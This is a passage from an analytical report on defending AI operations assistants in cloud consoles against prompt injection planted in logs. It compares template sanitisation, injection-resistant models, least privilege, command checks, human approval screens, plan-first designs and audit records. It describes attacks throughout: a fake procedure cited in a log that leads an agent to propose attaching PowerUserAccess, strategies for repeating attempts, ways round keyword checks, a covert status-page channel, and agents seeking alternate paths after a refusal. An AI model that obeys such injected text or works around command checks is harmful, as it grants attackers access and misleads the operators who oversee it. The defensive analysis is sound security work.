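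All twelve tasks in the AIOpsShield test involved either a wrongly configured network port or an unregistered database user, and neither fault depends on what a visitor typed. The test therefore supports using AIOpsShield for internal configuration faults but provides little evidence about faults that do depend on visitors' text. It measured the defence's side effects only by counting completed tasks, so the added delay and the work of maintaining the templates are unknown.

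### Attacks outside AIOpsShield's assumptions

AIOpsShield acts only when a record matches a template, so a record that matches none apparently reaches the agent unchanged. A new version of an application can introduce an error message that did not appear during set-up. A company that updates its software every week would have to repeat the set-up each time or withhold unfamiliar records from the agent. Withholding them would be safer but would hide new errors just when the agent needs them.

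Some text has no structure to split. Almost all of a support ticket, for example, comes from the customer, and the assistant has to read it to be useful. If the software replaced the body with "Ticket#7", the assistant would have nothing to summarise. The same applies to code-review comments and to much of the output that a supplier's package prints during a build.

Pasquini and colleagues also exclude attackers who can poison other inputs or tamper with the software supply chain. For example, one of the agent's own tools could be malicious and return a payload that never passed through the application's telemetry.

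The defence is harder to apply to security work than the paper suggests. The researchers expect their attack to carry over to AI systems that investigate intrusions, but the defence probably won't work as well there. An analyst's assistant needs to be able to tell that a web request contained an SQL injection, and rewriting the attacker's text removes the evidence. The request would look like any other with an unusual value. A vendor might run a conventional detector on the original value first and send the model a fixed label such as "SQL injection attempt". The model would then receive the finding without the attacker's words, but only for attacks that the detector recognises.

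An attacker can also influence telemetry without injecting text, by choosing how many errors to cause and where. A burst of failures could still start an investigation or lead to an unnecessary fix, but the attacker would have far less control over which fix the agent proposed.

Console vendors could apply part of this method fairly easily. Google knows which field of its own request logs contains the User-Agent header, so it could replace the header's contents before Gemini reads the entry, without a crawler. That would have blocked the route Tenable used. Customers' own programs are harder to cover, because each writes records in its own format and the vendor can't simply send test requests to all of them.

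### Models trained to resist injection

Developers also train models on documents containing injected instructions and reward answers that continue the original task. Unlike AIOpsShield, this training leaves the evidence intact, and it can help with text from any source. As Pasquini and colleagues suggest, it is probably why ordinary prompt injections failed completely against GPT-4o in the AIOpsDoom comparison.

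The effect varies widely between models, even those from the same company. Shah measured how often models ran LogJack's planted commands word for word, and the 95% confidence intervals for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0% to 2.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (4.9% to 14.2%) don't overlap. Customers therefore can't judge a model's resistance by its developer. Even Sonnet, which ran no planted commands word for word in 160 trials, could have a real rate of about one in 43.

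Developers often publish the results of prompt injection tests in a system card, a document that describes a new model and its safety tests. How well these results apply to a console depends on how closely the test resembled reading logs. For example, a test in which web pages tell the model to send an email would not measure how it responds to an error message that gives a plausible cause and fix. The results also depend on whether the attacker could see failures and try again, which tools the model had, and whether extra filters were active. A vendor that uses the same model with different instructions and tools needs to run its own tests.

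### Low success rates and repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 8.8% in LogJack and 50 attempts, this is

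$$1 - (1 - 0.088)^{50} = 1 - 0.912^{50} \approx 0.99$$

or about 99%. The next table repeats the calculation for lower rates. The middle one is the upper end of Sonnet's confidence interval, and the last is a hypothetical model that fails once in a thousand attempts.

| Independent attempts | 8.8% per attempt | 2.3% per attempt | 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% | 1% |
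| 50 | 99% | 69% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 10% |

To keep the risk from 50 attempts below 1%, the model could fail no more than about once in 5,000 attempts. A test of 160 trials is much too small to establish such a rate.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some payloads work much better than others. Opus ran the planted command in 14 of 160 trials, and Shah doesn't report how these were spread over the 32 payloads. Three payloads that worked nearly every time could account for all of them. An attacker who kept repeating one of the other 29 would then never succeed, while one who tried all 32 once would almost certainly do so. When *q*, the success rate of a payload, varies, the chance that *n* repetitions of one randomly chosen payload will succeed at least once is

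$$P = \text{average of } \left[1 - (1 - q)^n\right] \text{ over all payloads}$$

This can't exceed the figure from the simple formula and may be far below it. In the extreme case, where 8.8% of payloads always work and the rest never do, it stays at 8.8% however often the attacker repeats the attempt.

In Canale's simulation, repeated attempts hid far fewer attacks than they would have if each attempt had succeeded independently. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the first attempt hid 22% of the targeted attacks. Eight independent attempts at that rate would have hidden 86%, but the eight attempts actually hid 56%, even though the attacking model could revise its text after each failure. Against Gemini 4, the first attempt hid 17%. Four independent attempts at that rate would have hidden about half, but the total stayed at 17%. Some attacks seem to have been hard to explain away however the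 attacker worded the story.

An attacker can send 50 poisoned requests in a minute, but if the assistant reads them all in one search, they amount to one attempt, because the model makes only one decision about them. Repetition may also make the model more likely to treat the text as an attack. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, more copies of a payload sometimes lowered its success rate. Over a longer period, defenders may block the attacker's address or the vendor may update the model, but the attacker may also learn which wording works, making later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

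An attacker can spread the 50 attempts across many organisations by sending each one the same payload, and any assistant that reads it may fail. A vendor's customers generally use the same model with the same hidden instructions, so a payload that the model reliably resists will fail almost everywhere. One that reliably misleads the model could affect a large share of the vendor's customers before anyone notices.

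## Defences on the way out: narrow permissions, command checks and human approval

If every filter misses a poisoned log entry and the assistant proposes the attacker's fix, whether the fix does any harm depends on what the assistant's account is permitted to do, which commands the receiving software accepts, and whether a person approves them. The account's permissions and the software's checks can block the fix even if nothing has detected the injection.

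### Least privilege in practice

The simplest measure is to give the assistant only read-only tools by default. Shah points out that a debugging agent that can only read logs and look up resources can't widen permissions or run an attacker's program, whatever the logs contain. But read-only tools can still expose secrets. Reading a stored password puts it in the model's input, and the network-testing command in the Amazon Q plug-in leaked a key without changing anything. A safe set of reading tools would exclude access to secrets and any command that contacts an outside address.

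If the assistant also has to make changes, the vendor can use separate accounts for diagnosis and repair. Bilal and colleagues similarly separate drafting a change from applying it. The separation achieves little if the part that makes repairs accepts free text from the part that diagnoses, because the attacker's explanation is then passed on with the request. Sentry's assistant passed a stranger's proposal to Cursor in this way. A form with fixed fields for the action, the resource and the new value would be safer, since ordinary code can check each field.

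Write access can also expire. If an agent needs it for three incidents a month and each grant lasts two hours, the agent has write access for 6 of about 720 hours, or less than 1% of the time. That would defeat most attacks that arrive at random times, but the attacker in AIOpsDoom triggers the alert and can choose a time when the agent is likely to have write access. Limiting each grant to specific resources helps more in that case, because a grant for repairing the sign-in service need not cover the backups.

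These limits delay repairs when the fault lies outside them. An operator who has to request another permission during an outage will be tempted to grant a wide one in advance next time.

### A check outside the model

A command check is ordinary software between the assistant and the cloud platform. It compares each proposed action with a set of rules, then allows it, holds it for human approval or refuses it. A persuasive log entry has no direct effect on the check, because the check doesn't process the model's reasons for the action.

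*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for the rules. Refusal rules come first, then rules that automatically approve low-risk actions, and a person reviews everything else. The framework sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

Shah recommends approving reads automatically, requiring a person's approval for writes, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights. Shah expects this to prevent most of the LogJack attacks but did not test it. Shah also says that checking the model's commands "partially succeeds" but gives no detection figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

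A check that looks for dangerous words in a command is easy to get round. AWS had treated "find" as harmless, although it can start other programs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, describes a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, which can contain any code. A console vendor can avoid much of this problem by giving the assistant no general command line and checking structured requests to the platform, in which the action and the resource are in separate fields.

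The check also has to cover different ways of getting the same result. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. This is often useful, but an assistant that is not allowed to attach a policy to a role might write the same permissions directly into the role. Ending the session after a few refusals would limit such attempts.

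Using another language model to classify the actions brings back some of the uncertainty. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a check that used a model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated rules that banned a category, the check missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. None of the tool descriptions was deliberately misleading. A console vendor knows its own tools and can label them by hand instead.

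Cloud platforms already have some checks of this kind. Microsoft says its Azure assistant complies with Azure Policy, a service that lets customers set rules for their resources. If a customer forbids public storage, the platform can refuse to make storage public, whether a person or an assistant requests it.

Similar rules could stop all three harmful fixes in AIOpsDoom by blocking software versions with known serious flaws, software sources that the company hasn't approved, and settings below a security minimum. Pasquini and colleagues object that defences based on policies or expected behaviour don't transfer easily to incident response, because the task is open-ended. This is a strong objection to listing every permitted repair in advance. It is a weaker objection to listing forbidden results, although an attacker would look for a harmful change missing from the list.

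### A proposed change of access rights

Suppose an operator asks why a sign-in service is failing, and the assistant finds the LogJack entry that cites the made-up procedure SOP-2847. The entry contains a command that would attach PowerUserAccess, a ready-made policy that covers most AWS services, to a production program's role. The assistant summarises the entry and proposes the change.

A hypothetical command check has these rules:

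- Allow the assistant to read logs and settings, and to restart test services.
- Refuse requests to read stored passwords and keys.
- Hold all changes to production and all changes of access rights.
- Refuse a change of access rights in production if the assistant has read text that outsiders could write during the same session.

If several rules match, the strictest verdict applies:

$$\text{verdict} = \max\{v_i : \text{rule } i \text{ matches}\}, \qquad \text{allow} < \text{hold} < \text{refuse}$$

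If no rule matches, the software holds the action.

| Proposed action | Resource | Origin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the role's permissions | Production | Session that has read visitors' text | Allow |
| Restart the service | Test | The same session | Allow |
| Restart the service | Production | The same session | Hold |
| Attach PowerUserAccess | Production | The same session | Refuse |
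| Add one missing permission | Production | New session, from the operator's typed request | Hold |
| Read the database password | Production | Any session | Refuse |

The origin has to come from the software's own records, because a deceived model may describe the log entry as company procedure. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use a cautious rule for files that an agent creates:

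$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

Here *z′* is the new file, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the inputs the agent read, and 𝓛 is the record of a file's sources. The new file keeps the sources of every input, whether or not the agent copied anything from that input. In a console, the rule would label every proposal made after the agent reads its first visitor-written log entry as possibly influenced by an outsider.

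That seriously hinders troubleshooting. If the assistant had read visitors' logs before it proposed AWS's sample fix for the storage bucket, the check would have refused a correct change, and the operator would have had to retype the request in a new session.

A rule that refused the change only if the policy's name came from the log would be more precise and less annoying than the cautious rule, but easier to evade. PowerUserAccess is a standard name that also appears in AWS's documentation, so if the assistant had read both, the software could not determine which had prompted the proposal.

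Hossain and colleagues tested a check that tracked where files came from in simulated office tasks. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the check also blocked actions, including those for which it had too little evidence, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. These rates may not apply to consoles, where the material includes logs and access rules.

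Even a perfect check controls only the assistant, so an operator who trusts the false summary can still open the permissions page and attach the policy by hand. The refusal message therefore needs to include a warning that the recommendation may come from text supplied by a visitor, and advice to look up SOP-2847 in the company's own procedures.

### Approval and approval fatigue

AWS used human approval to fix the flaws in Amazon Q Developer. On 17 July 2025, it released version 1.22.0 of the plug-in's language server, which asks for confirmation before running "find", "grep" or "echo". The later fix for the data leak extended this to "ping" and "dig". On 1 August, AWS added confirmation to Kiro, its AI programming tool, for changes to settings files that could make it run an attacker's code. This fix applies only in Supervised mode, so customers who choose Autopilot aren't asked. Both are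 programming tools, but a console vendor faces the same choice between speed and confirmation.

The fixes close the route that let a command run unseen. They also add approval prompts for very common commands such as "grep", which programmers use all day to search text. An operator who has approved a hundred harmless searches may not read the next prompt carefully.

There is some evidence for this approval fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 file incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, so some must have involved both. Some users switched on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

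People approve excessive actions even when they have time to consider them. In Yan's study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. They approved a needless call to the airport in 88% of cases, but a public post about the user's travel in only 21%. The study used consumer tasks with no attacker, but its results support the main objection to human approval, that people let through actions that look harmless.

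AIOpsDoom's remedies resemble ordinary repairs for this reason. Pasquini and colleagues did not show them to engineers, so nobody knows how many would have accepted the database downgrade.

Standing rules can reduce the number of prompts, but only if people use them to allow or forbid actions in advance. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Each person saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan compared whole designs, so can't say which feature caused the higher approval rate. An organisation that set most of its command-check rules to "hold" would probably have a similar problem.

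Vendors of programming agents can also reduce approval prompts by running commands in a sandbox without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that this cut the prompts in its programming agent, Claude Code, by 84%. Sandboxing is less useful in a console, where a repair has to change the real system. Vendors can also have a language model review the requests, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that users often have little or no control over such reviewers. Injected text that reached the reviewer could mislead it too.

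### What an approval screen has to show

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. For the policy proposed in the worked example, that line would contain a real role and a real AWS policy, but nothing that reveals the danger.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an office agent's requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injected note made it build the attachment from raw invoices. The recipient was approved and the file name was ordinary, so the request looked fine on its own. Each participant used one of four screens.

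| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

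Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts gave a further reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this effect is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

In a study where half the requests were unsafe, unpaid volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones even with the best approval screen. An operator may see thousands of legitimate proposals before a malicious one and would have less reason to be suspicious. But an experienced administrator may recognise a bad change that a volunteer would miss.

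For the worked example, a useful screen would contain the following:

| Item | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| The original request | "Why is the sign-in service failing?" |
| The exact change | The role's present permissions beside those it would have afterwards |
| The effect | The production program would gain access to most AWS services |
| The evidence | The original log entry, with the error message highlighted |
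| Who could have written it | Anyone who can cause an error on the sign-in page |
| Independent support | SOP-2847 does not appear in the company's procedures |
| How to undo it | The command that removes the policy, and a warning that it can't retrieve copied data |

Ordinary software should produce these items, because the assistant's own explanation may repeat the attacker's. The screen should also display invisible characters, which could disguise some commands in the Amazon Q flaws. If any detail changes after approval, the software must ask for approval again. *Let the Agent Do It?* supports the last row of the table: it suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. Of these items, a label for who could have written the evidence most directly addresses log injection, but the study by Hossain and colleagues did not test it separately.

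Microsoft says that the preview of Azure's observability agent shows its analysis, evidence and investigation steps, and that customers must validate the results before they act. A careful operator can check the agent's work, but Microsoft doesn't say in its description whether the agent marks the parts of the evidence that outsiders could have written.

### Planning before reading

Some designs prevent outsiders' text from determining the assistant's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

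| Design | How it works | Console task that fits | Console task that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives the results | Running a standard health check | Explaining what the check found |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any data | Producing a weekly usage report | Following clues through logs |
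| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each record and may give only a restricted answer | Sorting failed sign-ins into categories | Finding a pattern across records |
| Dual model | One model reads the text without tools; another uses tools and receives only a placeholder for the text | Looking up the server named in a ticket | Choosing the next step from an error's meaning |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before the data arrives | Checking every bucket for public access | Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault |
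| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt once it has become a query | Answering a pasted question about a setting | Interpreting the result in the light of that question |

The console examples are inferred from the designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten other applications, two of which resemble a console assistant. They note that a file-management assistant is difficult to hold to a fixed plan when one command depends on the result of another. They also find that if the model in a database assistant cannot see query results, it cannot judge whether it has enough data to answer the question.

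Troubleshooting often needs both abilities. A fixed plan suits a permission error on a bucket fairly well, because the assistant can decide in advance to read the bucket and role policies. When a website is slow, the first log search may point to the database, the network or a recent update, so the assistant has to choose its next query based on text that an attacker may have written.

A fixed plan also leaves the contents of each step open to manipulation. If the plan includes general tools for finding and moving files, an injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public location, so narrow tools are still necessary. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes checking the whole plan against fixed security policies before execution and then not allowing the plan to change.

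*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, describes the remaining weakness of the dual-model design. An injection can't add an action to a fixed plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Labels that track private data through the plan help prevent leaks, but they are insufficient if they don't also track the choices based on that data.

Suppose a plan posts "fault found" or "no fault found" on a public status page, depending on the isolated model's answer. An injected instruction makes the model answer "fault" only if a private setting is switched on. The attacker can then infer from the posted message whether the setting is on, even though neither message mentions it. To prevent this, the software has to treat the choice of message as private too.

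None of the designs guarantees a true summary. A console could perhaps combine them with ordinary troubleshooting by letting the assistant investigate freely with read-only tools, and then planning the change in a new session from the operator's typed instruction. The plan would contain only what the operator asked for, though a false summary might still have led the operator to ask for the attacker's fix.

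### Audit records and reversible changes

If a harmful change gets through, investigators need to know which text led to it. The record of each change should therefore include the log entries the assistant read, as well as the time, the account used, the exact command, the result of the command check, the person who approved the change and the previous setting.

Storing all the text an assistant reads takes a lot of space, because it can include a great deal of telemetry. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full records. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, which investigators can use to check that a copy is unchanged. They can't recover the text from the hash if the original log has expired, so the records behind a change of access rights should probably be kept longer than the rest.

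Product settings can make an injection harder to investigate. Microsoft keeps conversations with the preview observability agent for up to 30 days and then deletes them, so a company that discovered an injection after six weeks could no longer retrieve the conversation from the service. Microsoft also makes no additional copy of the telemetry. Repeating the question would be a poor substitute, since the agent doesn't always give the same result.

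Logging each stage separately makes a failure easier to find. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that split diagnosis into four logged stages, so its developers could find the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the rest. With a poisoned log, they might learn whether the search retrieved the payload, the diagnosis relied on it, or a later step turned a correct diagnosis into a bad command.

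Making changes reversible limits the damage they can do. The software can save the old setting before each change, and Bilal and colleagues recommend applying a change to a small part of the system first, with conditions that automatically reverse it. Automatic reversal works well for repairs that cause visible faults. It may fail against AIOpsDoom, because a vulnerable database can still run normally. The attacker can also stop sending the requests that caused the errors, so the change would appear to have fixed the problem.

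Reversing a setting can leave some of the harm in place. An operator can remove PowerUserAccess in seconds, but an attacker who used it in the meantime may have copied data or created another way in. Deleting backups is even worse, unless the platform keeps deleted files for a while. Such actions belong under "hold" or "refuse", even if they rarely go wrong.

### What each measure stops and costs

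| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Actions outside the account's permissions and the assistant's tools | False reports and harmful use of permitted actions | Delays when a repair needs more access |
| Command check | Forbidden actions, whatever reason the model gives | Harmful changes that no rule covers, and changes made by hand | Writing rules, and repeating refused but legitimate requests |
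| Human approval | Changes that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Fixes that look ordinary, especially when the reviewer is tired | Time and attention for every prompt |
| Planning before reading | New actions chosen by outsiders' text | False answers and altered values | Weaker troubleshooting |
| Audit records | Nothing at the time, but they help to find the cause and the affected systems | The original attack | Storage, and private data to protect |
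| Reversible changes | Lasting damage to settings | Copied data and anything else done before the reversal | Slower rollout, and tests of the reversal |

Least privilege and command checks are the best first defences for an assistant that can make changes, because their effect doesn't depend on how convincing the injected text is. Human approval can fail because the wording that misled the model may also mislead the reviewer. Approval is most useful for the few changes that the rules can't clearly allow or block, where an operator has time to read the original log entry.
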